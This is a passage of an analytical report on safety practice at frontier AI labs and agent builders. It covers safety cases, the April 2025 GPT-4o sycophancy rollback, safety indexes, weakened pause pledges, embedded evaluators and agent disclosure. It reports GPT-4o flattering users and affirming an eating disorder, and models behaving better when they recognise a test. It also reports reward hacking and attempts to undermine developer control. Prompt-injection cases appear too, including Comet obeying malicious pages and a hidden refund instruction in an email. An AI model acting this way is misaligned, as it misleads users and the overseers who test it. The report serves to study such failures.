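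Outside evidence also shows that models don't always behave as their developers' documents describe. *SpecEval* (2025) compares the behaviour of 16 models with guidelines from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its main analysis finds significant and consistent discrepancies, even with a developer's own model as the judge.

Chan adds that readers often cannot tell whether a clause has a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model, discusses avoiding actions that destroy data, but does not clearly evaluate whether the model pauses to ask for approval when it should. Chan wants developers to report a test for every behaviour or explain why there is none. But he warns that this pressure to prove compliance might lead developers to make their requirements vaguer or leave out the difficult ones.

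### Building a safety case for a frontier model

A regulator cannot decide whether to allow a release from a score alone. Someone has to explain why the score matters, which is the purpose of a safety case. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments and describe a common structure of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is true or false, evidence is something like a test result, and an argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim.

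In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start with a claim about the whole system and divide it into claims about its parts. They know what each part should do, can search systematically for ways it might fail, and do not change the design after approval without reopening the safety case. Lee and colleagues argue that this method does not transfer directly to AI. Developers cannot trace a model's behaviour to the function of its parts, and they often lack a correct answer to compare its output with, which is the oracle problem that scientific programmers also face. The company that deploys a model may also not control it, because the supplier can update it without notice.

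Safety cases for AI therefore depend more on what a model does than on how its developers designed it. One common kind is an "inability" argument, which tries to show that a model cannot do something dangerous. Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for cyberattacks. A simplified case of this kind might run as follows:

1. **Main claim:** releasing this model will not significantly increase the risk of severe cyberattacks.
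2. **Threats:** the main danger is that it could help unskilled attackers break into company networks.
3. **Proxy tasks:** anyone who could carry out such an attack could also complete a set of easier tasks in a test network.
4. **Evidence:** the model failed these tasks, even when experts gave it tools and coached it.
5. **Conditions:** the case applies only to this version of the model with these tools.

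Critics can challenge each step on specific grounds. If the second step omits a serious threat, such as skilled attackers working ten times faster with the model's help, good results in the fourth step won't make the argument sound. The model might also have failed only because the testers didn't find the right way to draw out its abilities.

Once a model can complete the tasks, the developer can no longer make an inability argument and has to argue instead that its safeguards will prevent misuse. Lee and colleagues cite an example by Clymer and colleagues that combines an analysis of likely attackers, red-team results and plans for responding to incidents. Such an argument is harder to make because the safeguards have to withstand people who want to use the model's dangerous ability.

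Model updates can also make a safety case outdated. Cârlan and colleagues propose linking its claims to live measurements, so that developers revise it when the evidence changes. Other safety cases rest on comparison, such as the claim that the AI system is no worse than an existing human or automated one, but Lee and colleagues note that often nobody formally certified the existing system.

A safety case for a general-purpose model is still possible, but it is narrower and less durable than one for an aircraft. Ord and colleagues warned about the collider that a very low estimate of risk is only as good as the argument behind it, and the same is true here. With arguments this new, the chance of a flaw is probably much higher than one in 1,000.

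### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a Bloomberg report of one test, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT provided them.

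According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but did harm in combination. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the honest reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

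The company had checked the update in several ways before launch:

| Check | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of abilities and behaviour | Results generally looked good |
| A trial with a small number of users (an "A/B test") | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about tone and style |
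| A test for sycophancy | The launch process did not include one |

The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers to high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. A person asking for praise is not malicious and may not mention anything that looks high-stakes.

OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The trial was a particularly poor way to detect flattery because people often enjoy it, so a more flattering model might well have got better results.

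OpenAI's Model Spec already contained a rule against sycophancy two months before the GPT-4o update. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists the rule. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* records that OpenAI released a set of prompts with that version to test how well models followed the document. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. But nobody had turned the rule into a test that the update had to pass.

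Even a test might not have stopped the launch. OpenAI did measure some kinds of misbehaviour, such as hallucination (making things up) and deception, but it used the results more to track progress than to block releases. So the process lacked both the test and a rule for what to do after a bad result.

This failure only partly supports Gebru and Torres's argument. The update failed in ordinary conversation, which was ChatGPT's main use and easy to foresee, and it broke a rule that OpenAI had already published. However, OpenAI also wrote that many people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Users had in effect given the product a new purpose, and OpenAI had not yet updated its tests to match.

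OpenAI was updating a consumer product, so curiosity does not explain the launch either. The company gave more weight to its users' approval than to its own experts' doubts. The users' preference was real, as was the airlines' wish to avoid retraining their pilots, and in both cases what customers wanted made a hazard easier to overlook.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behavioural problems, including those with personality and deception, as reasons to block a release. It also planned to let some users try new versions early, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Its most important commitment was to block launches on expert judgement even when the measurements look good, but the announcement did not name anyone with the authority to do that.

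## Safety work at frontier AI laboratories

Users in a trial liked a GPT-4o update that made the model more flattering, so OpenAI launched it. Consumer businesses make decisions this way, but OpenAI and several of its rivals began as research groups. If curiosity explains how much safety work the laboratories do, they must still be curiosity-driven in some important way.

### From research groups to product companies

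OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic have described their founding aims in terms of research or public benefit, without mentioning customers. When Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, they announced that it would develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". DeepMind's founders, who started their company in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014, wanted to "solve intelligence". Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, still refers to its "mission and origin as a safety research lab" in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

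Frontier AI laboratories are not driven purely by curiosity either, since they want to build intelligence as well as understand it. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", which is closer to a product description than to a research question.

Building such systems is extremely expensive. *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, an Interconnects commentary from autumn 2024, describes OpenAI's change from a quirky research company into "the ChatGPT company". It argues that a laboratory needs something like $100 billion for the next generations of models, and can raise that much only by looking normal to investors or belonging to a big technology company. On this view, the cost of computing has made the laboratories' safety testing resemble that of Google and its peers, even though their employees' beliefs have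 not changed. The commentary offers no internal evidence for this, but the sums involved are large. In November 2025 Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, expected the company to end the year with annualised revenue of more than $20 billion.

Curiosity, the pursuit of general intelligence and commercial rivalry should lead to different safety work:

| Motive | What a laboratory should do if this motive dominates |
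|---|---|
| Curiosity | Study how its models behave, including dangerously, publish the results, and feel no hurry to release anything |
| Pursuit of general intelligence | Prepare for extreme dangers, neglect everyday ones, and use new models early to speed up its own research |
| Commercial rivalry | Test for what customers notice, release when rivals do, and keep only those safety promises that rivals also keep |

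The laboratories show signs of curiosity, need and rivalry. They publish a lot of research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which looks like curiosity. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its own staff were already using a new model widely before outside testers had finished examining it, as one would expect of a company in a hurry to build better models. One of the institute's reviewers also criticised the laboratories for an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities", disconnected from risks that have already killed people. The evidence of rivalry is strongest in how they release models and in what has happened to their promises to pause.

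### "Research preview" and "experimental"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" to get users' feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. It warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers. OpenAI published a blog post with the launch instead of a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests and safeguards.

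The stated reason has some merit, because users find faults that testers miss. But this research does not need an unlimited number of users. Suppose a model responds dangerously in one conversation in 100,000. A trial in which 1,000 people have ten conversations each would probably miss the fault, since it would produce only 0.1 cases on average. With 100,000 people there would be about ten cases, enough to notice and study. With 100 million there would be 10,000, and nearly all the additional cases would harm somebody without teaching the developer much.

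Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023. On 1 February OpenAI announced a $20-a-month subscription, about two months after it had released ChatGPT as a research preview.

Rivalry also influenced the timing of the launch. Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* in February 2023 that OpenAI's executives had worried about other companies releasing chatbots first. OpenAI's board, which had formal authority over the company, had no chance to object. Helen Toner, a board member at the time, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the launch from Twitter.

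Google used a similar label for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released as "experimental" on 25 March 2025 and opened to free users within days. At first it published no model card (Google's name for a system card). Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that this was because the release was experimental and Google wanted feedback before making the model generally available. She said Google had already tested the model's safety and had people attack it. The card appeared about three weeks after the release, and critics said it lacked detail. That August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a transparency promise it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments.

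If Doshi was right, the word "experimental" delayed outsiders' chance to judge Google's testing but did not reduce the testing itself. The public was already using the model during that delay. A scientist who calls a script a prototype is in a similar position once other people depend on the script.

How Google labels its models and the changes it makes to them still affects what it publishes. Its AI division, Google DeepMind, told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing it and had not mentioned them in the model card. Google DeepMind publishes more detailed reports under its safety framework, but it did not count 3.1 Pro as a "new" flagship model for that purpose.

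### How much of a laboratory works on safety?

Good figures are hard to find for the share of staff, computing power or publications that each laboratory devotes to safety. These would be the obvious measures for comparing laboratories.

The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time researchers and engineers worked mainly on technical safety. Only Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave a headcount. It reported "10+" people on a team that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's restrictions. OpenAI instead listed eight subteams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta named teams. Even complete headcounts would leave out security engineers and the product staff who fix dangerous behaviour as part of their ordinary work.

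The best-known figure for computing power devoted to safety is a pledge by OpenAI. In July 2023 the company set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves, and it pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured *to date*, spread over four years. This amount was fixed, so its share of OpenAI's total would fall as the company grew. If the total tripled every year, for example, it would be 27 times as large after three years, and the whole pledge would equal less than 1% of it (20% ÷ 27).

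Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024, writing that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported soon afterwards that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never delivered the 20% it had promised. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike went to Anthropic to do similar work. Interconnects concluded that OpenAI could no longer keep such a promise as its investments and competition grew. OpenAI continued its safety research under other leaders, and in 2026 it listed subjects including interpretability, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour. But no frontier laboratory appears to publish how much of its computing power goes to safety.

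The share of a laboratory's work that goes to safety is difficult to define. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a laboratory could count all of that training as safety work or none of it.

The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI research articles published between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety. The estimate is old and covers the whole field, including universities, so it is weak evidence about the laboratories' current work. The laboratories also release much of their safety work as blog posts and system cards, which a count of articles would miss, and they may keep some findings secret because publishing them would help attackers.

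Funding commitments are also a poor measure of safety engineering. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its nonprofit foundation had committed $25 billion to curing disease and making society resilient to AI. The foundation planned to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year of March 2026. These figures don't show how much will go to AI safety or how carefully the company tests its own models.

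All of these figures would measure inputs. A laboratory could spend a fifth of its budget on excellent safety research and still ignore the results when it releases a model, so it is more informative to know what the laboratory tests and who can stop a release.

### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has tried to grade companies on such practices. Its July 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six results.

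| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
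| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

One passage in the index gives OpenAI a C+, but its score is just below the 2.3 that a C+ requires.

The three leaders tie on "risk assessment", the area closest to testing and hazard analysis, so Anthropic's overall lead comes from other areas, such as governance and openness. The leaders test versions of their models that they have trained to help with any request, because a refusal could hide a dangerous ability. They also bring in outside testers and pay people who find flaws. But none of the nine companies had run a controlled trial to measure how much the models that reviewers graded help people do harm, and hardly any had a truly independent expert check their safety tests.

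A curiosity-driven origin does not determine how much safety work a company does, because companies with similar origins and aims can score very differently. xAI and Anthropic both set out to build the most capable AI they could, but Anthropic scored four times as high.

The scores do not consistently fit the theory that curiosity-driven development gets less safety engineering. xAI, whose stated mission is to understand the universe, received a failing score, as did DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2023 that curiosity drove the company's research. But Mistral, a French company that sells models to identifiable customers in business and government, scored lowest of all. Anthropic, which still calls itself a research laboratory by origin, scored highest. Its founders were especially interested in how AI could go wrong, so the subject of a laboratory's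 curiosity may matter more than the amount.

Regulation probably explains some of the differences. The Future of Life Institute notes that five American companies published or updated their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. However, Mistral had no framework even though it is based in the European Union. Nine companies are too few to separate the effects of law, money and founders' beliefs.

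### Criticism of the index

The institute cannot verify what companies report, and it acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure. xAI answered the survey for every earlier edition but not for this one, and its grade fell from D to F. The missing response may explain part of that fall, although the reviewers also criticised xAI's model Grok for producing sexual images of real people, including minors. Z.ai reported that it had all five of the emergency measures in the survey, including a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

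Some of the indicators have little to do with safety engineering. A company's grade for information sharing depends partly on whether it answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. A different panel might have given higher grades for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI at least as capable as people. The broad ranking would have been less likely to change, because some companies had documented tests while others had published almost nothing.

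Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. It publishes its models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that business customers can modify the models and add the safety controls they need. It also objected to a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. That is a fair argument about who should control a model's behaviour, but it does not explain why Mistral had no published safety framework. Because a company cannot recall weights it has published, it has more reason to look for dangerous abilities before release.

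### Safety frameworks and the promise to pause

The capability thresholds in the laboratories' safety frameworks resemble CERN's beam limits, but they are rarely numerical. If a rule applies once a model "substantially" helps an amateur make a weapon, honest people can disagree about when that has happened.

Authority to enforce the frameworks is also weak. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases, and xAI's does not specify who decides. Anthropic has a named official for its framework and promises outside reviews of its risk reports.

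The most serious criticism is that companies have weakened their commitments to pause. Earlier frameworks committed them to stop developing or releasing a model if they could not make it safe enough. Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI now allows itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively dropped its commitment and that Meta had weakened its own.

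A respectable argument supports these conditions. Suppose a careful laboratory has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and three careless rivals have a 3% chance each. The chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6%. If the careful laboratory pauses and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 8.7%. But if its customers and staff move to the rivals, who then rush and raise their risk to 3.5% each, the chance rises to 10.1%. With these illustrative numbers, pausing does more harm than good if each rival's risk rises above about 3.3%.

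The argument for making safety promises conditional on what rivals do depends on how strongly those rivals would react, which is very hard to estimate. It also depends on the laboratory being more careful than its rivals, which every laboratory can believe about itself. If all of them make their promises conditional, each can wait for the others and none has to stop. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

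In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But each wanted several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None promised to pause first or specified what would trigger or end a pause. By contrast, CERN ran its collider at half energy for two years because of faulty joints, but no other machine could have overtaken it in that time.

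Commercial pressure does not always weaken safety work. Before releasing a model, OpenAI now tests it in long conversations with simulated users who discuss self-harm or become emotionally dependent, because some problems do not appear in a single reply. It introduced these tests after users' families began suing AI companies over suicides. In the precaution model, such lawsuits raise λ, the share of the harm that a developer expects to pay for. They cannot raise λ for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company owns.

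### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside experts used to examine a model mainly shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. By then, the company may already have used the model internally for a long time, and some of the worst risks could arise during that use. Safety also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test by prompting a model. And models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave better in tests than in use.

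In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. He committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Although rivalry had weakened the promises to pause, it helped spread this safety measure.

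In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that the first team of independent evaluators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information from their reports but cannot veto publication.

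OpenAI followed in November with a more limited pilot. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that its staff may publicly explain the limits on their work.
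- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests, to find out how well they detect deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agreed but welcomed the pilot as a credible, voluntary start by OpenAI.

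This kind of access can reveal information that is missing from a public document. In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version of the same report. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but it made the speed-up sound smaller than Anthropic's staff thought it might be. Readers still had to take METR's word for much of this, because the published version left out most of the evidence.

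METR can also find faults that a company has missed. According to a list of METR's work, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. METR's earlier document reviews also had some effect. When METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI automating AI research, it expected the company to revise the public report and promised to publish another review if any changes affected METR's conclusions.

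Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank supervisor acts for a government with legal powers over the bank, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff and that it shares a building with some of them.

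The objection that outside evaluators lack authority is the hardest to answer, because METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing but cannot delay a release. The objection that evaluators are too close to the laboratories is weaker than it looks, since few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those people know one another. Boeing employees who acted for the regulator depended on the company for their pay, whereas OpenAI reports no financial ties with METR apart from giving it free use of OpenAI's models for testing.

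### The White House deadlines

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that included independent audits, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

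| What each company will do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | End of 2026 |
| Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members check whether it is keeping to the accord | End of January 2027 |

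The requirement for an internal team changes little for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, which already have several. It could matter more at xAI, where the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

The companies will write the minimum standards they are audited against, and may do so up to a month after hiring the auditor. The standards will also cover only some dangers. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as wanting controls that stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". A chatbot could meet that requirement and still encourage a user's eating disorder.

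Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, then release several models before anyone reports on them. Of the three companies that failed the July index, xAI is covered through SpaceX, but DeepSeek and Mistral did not sign the pledges.

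## Safety work at companies that build on AI models

Most businesses that build products on frontier models did not sign the White House accord. But if developing a product to meet a customer's need leads to more safety engineering, these businesses should still do more of it than the laboratories. A company that sells software for answering questions about hotel bookings, for example, knows who will use it and roughly what they will ask.

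The most detailed comparison concerns AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. An agent that can send emails or spend money can do harm without a person first acting on its advice, so its developer has a particularly good reason to look for hazards.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information about 30 agents as of 31 December 2025, selected from 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to pursue a goal with little supervision, make at least three tool calls in a row by itself, and be able to change things as well as read them. It also had to be prominent, for example because its developer was worth at least $1 billion, as well as publicly available, usable without programming skills, and capable of general-purpose work.

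Twelve of the agents were chat applications, and five worked mainly through a web browser or a device's screen. The other 13 were enterprise platforms, where businesses set up agents to automate work such as sales and customer support.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields of information for each agent. Each person handled particular fields for all 30 agents, which helps consistency, and a colleague checked every entry. The researchers did not test the agents. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments.

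Developers published much less about how they keep their agents safe than about what the agents do. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in the eight safety fields (56%), compared with 92 of the 1,110 entries in the other 37 fields (about 8%).

Across the eight safety fields, enterprise agents lacked information in 66% of entries, browser agents in 60% and chat agents in 44%.

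Only four agents had their own system cards (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use), and only three had documented testing by outsiders (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex). Frontier laboratories made all of these agents. The count of four system cards may be too high, because the entry for Claude Code relies on the card for its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5, and elsewhere the paper gives the count as two.

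Companies also meant different things by safety. Staufer and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported on misuse, autonomy and catastrophic risks, while enterprise platforms treated safety mainly as data security and compliance. Many platforms hold certificates such as SOC 2, for which an auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data. Such an audit can show that only authorised users can open a customer database, but not what an agent with authorised access will do there, such as deleting the wrong records.

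Business customers probably explain much of this emphasis. They have legal duties to protect personal data, so they ask suppliers for proof of data security, and suppliers provide it. Their need led to specification and checking, but for a hazard they already knew about.

### ChatGPT Agent, Perplexity Comet and HubSpot Breeze

Staufer and colleagues describe one popular product of each type in more detail:

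| | ChatGPT Agent | Perplexity Comet | HubSpot Breeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Carrying out tasks on websites for a ChatGPT user | Browsing the web for its user | Automating work with a business's customer records |
| Human approval | Required for sensitive steps, such as paying | None once a task has started | Required by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it |
| Containment | A virtual computer with limited network access | None documented, apart from defences against hidden instructions | Mostly confined to the business's own data and tools |
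| Published safety tests | A system card covering misuse, false statements, weapons, hacking and autonomy | None for Comet itself | A security test by an outside firm, without methods or results |

A browser agent such as Perplexity's Comet can be useful to an identifiable person and still face almost unlimited conditions, because it reads pages that strangers wrote. Those pages may contain instructions meant for the agent, and an attack that gets the agent to obey them as though they came from its user is called prompt injection. Security researchers found in 2025 that malicious pages could give Comet commands, and that a specially written link could extract data from services the user had connected to it. Perplexity had published research on preventing prompt injection, but no results showing how well Comet resisted it.

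Breeze's much narrower job probably makes it safer in one respect, since an agent that works mostly with a company's own records encounters fewer hostile web pages. This supports part of the argument for need-driven development, because a limited purpose lets engineers remove a hazard by restricting what the agent can reach. However, the benefit comes from the design, and HubSpot published much less about its testing than OpenAI did.

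### Why the index does not settle the question

The enterprise agents had the most gaps, which counts against the prediction that builders with business customers do more safety engineering and publish it. But the index measures what companies disclose, and a builder may show its test results only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, while laboratories face more public pressure to publish.

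The eight safety fields are also an imperfect measure of safety work. One records benchmark scores for what an agent can do, and another records known incidents, so a blank there may mean that none are known. Tests of the underlying model generally did not count unless they covered its use as an agent. This rule makes sense because an agent's tools and permissions create new hazards, but it favours laboratories, whose model tests increasingly cover such use. A builder that relies on OpenAI's tests of a GPT model gets no credit for choosing a well-tested component.

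The categories also mix laboratories with builders. The enterprise group includes OpenAI's AgentKit and Google's Gemini Enterprise, and the chat group includes Manus, which began as an application builder. Manus tied with Moonshot, a laboratory that trains its own models, for the least safety information, with one field out of eight. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight. Laboratories thus covered the full range of results, much as they did in the AI Safety Index.

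Company size may explain some of the difference, since a start-up with 20 employees can't staff a safety team like Google's. But size can't explain all of it, because the enterprise group also includes products from Microsoft, IBM, SAP and Salesforce.

The most important limitation is that Staufer and colleagues left out products for a single field, such as legal research, which should be the easiest to specify. For example, a tool that only extracts totals from invoices has few requirements, and every invoice has a correct answer. If need-driven builders do better anywhere, it should be with products like these.

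An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had a broader selection that included some specialised agents. It covered 67 agents available in 2024, of which 18 were academic projects. It recorded a public safety policy for 13 agents, results of internal safety tests for five and results of outside tests for six. So even the broader selection found few builders with published safety tests. But it also excluded products that could do only one narrow task, and the two editions' criteria differed too much for a comparison to show a trend.

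### One hazard and three companies

An agent often depends on a company that trained the model, a company that built the product and a customer that set it up. If safety belongs to the whole system in use, as Dobbe argues, somebody has to look at all three contributions together. Staufer and colleagues point out that the product builder cannot foresee every setting where customers will use an agent, and customers cannot inspect the model.

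Consider an online shop whose agent reads customers' emails and issues refunds. A fraudster sends an email with instructions in white text on a white background, telling the agent to refund an order that never existed. Each company could do something about this, and each has a plausible reason to leave it to another:

| Company | What it could do | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Train the model to ignore instructions hidden in emails | It does not know that this agent can pay out money |
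| Product builder | Limit refunds, or require a person to approve them | It does not know which refunds are normal for this shop, so it makes the limit optional |
| Shop | Turn on the limit and check unusual refunds | It assumes that the other two have tested the agent |

Suppose the model obeys one hidden instruction in 200 and each shop receives two such emails a day. Each shop will pay one false refund every 100 days on average, which may look like an ordinary mistake. If 1,000 shops use the product, they will pay ten false refunds a day. The builder could notice this pattern even though no single shop can, but only if it monitors what the agents do. For many enterprise agents, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether anyone can monitor individual tasks.

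The precaution model shows why sharing the loss can make things worse. With the earlier illustrative figures, a company that bears all the harm spends $4.6 million on safety and leaves a 2% chance of an accident. Now let three companies each bear a third of the harm, and assume that a dollar spent by any of them reduces the risk equally. Each will stop spending even though another dollar would still save the three of them together almost three. Their combined spending is

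(1/0.5)·ln(10/3) ≈ $2.4 million

and the chance of an accident rises to 6%. The companies could avoid this with a contract that assigns the work to whoever can do it most cheaply. That requires them to identify the hazard beforehand and to share what they know about it.

A laboratory that sells its own agent has an advantage in safety work because it controls the model, the tools and the interface. OpenAI can respond to a weakness in ChatGPT Agent by retraining the model or adding an approval step. HubSpot, which uses only OpenAI's models for Breeze, can add an approval step but has to ask OpenAI for a better model.

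### How AI medical devices reach the market

The index excludes narrow products, and medical AI partly fills that gap. Software for finding bleeding in brain scans, for example, has a defined user and task, and in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can block its sale.

Most AI medical devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance. The maker chooses a similar device already legally on the market and shows that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. Roughly, this means that both have the same intended use and that any technical differences do not make the new device less safe or effective. A separate process, De Novo, is for new kinds of device that have no suitable comparison, so their makers have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly.

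Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) object in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that gaps in evidence can pass from one device to the next, because the older device may itself have gained clearance by resembling a still older one. If the first device in such a chain detects 95% of bleeds, and each new one detects two percentage points fewer than the last, a drop small enough for it to pass as equivalent, the sixth will detect only 85%.

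The process is defensible because a device with years of use has a record that a new design lacks, and requiring a full clinical trial for every small improvement would keep better devices from patients. This defence is weaker for AI, because two programs with the same purpose may make quite different mistakes.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

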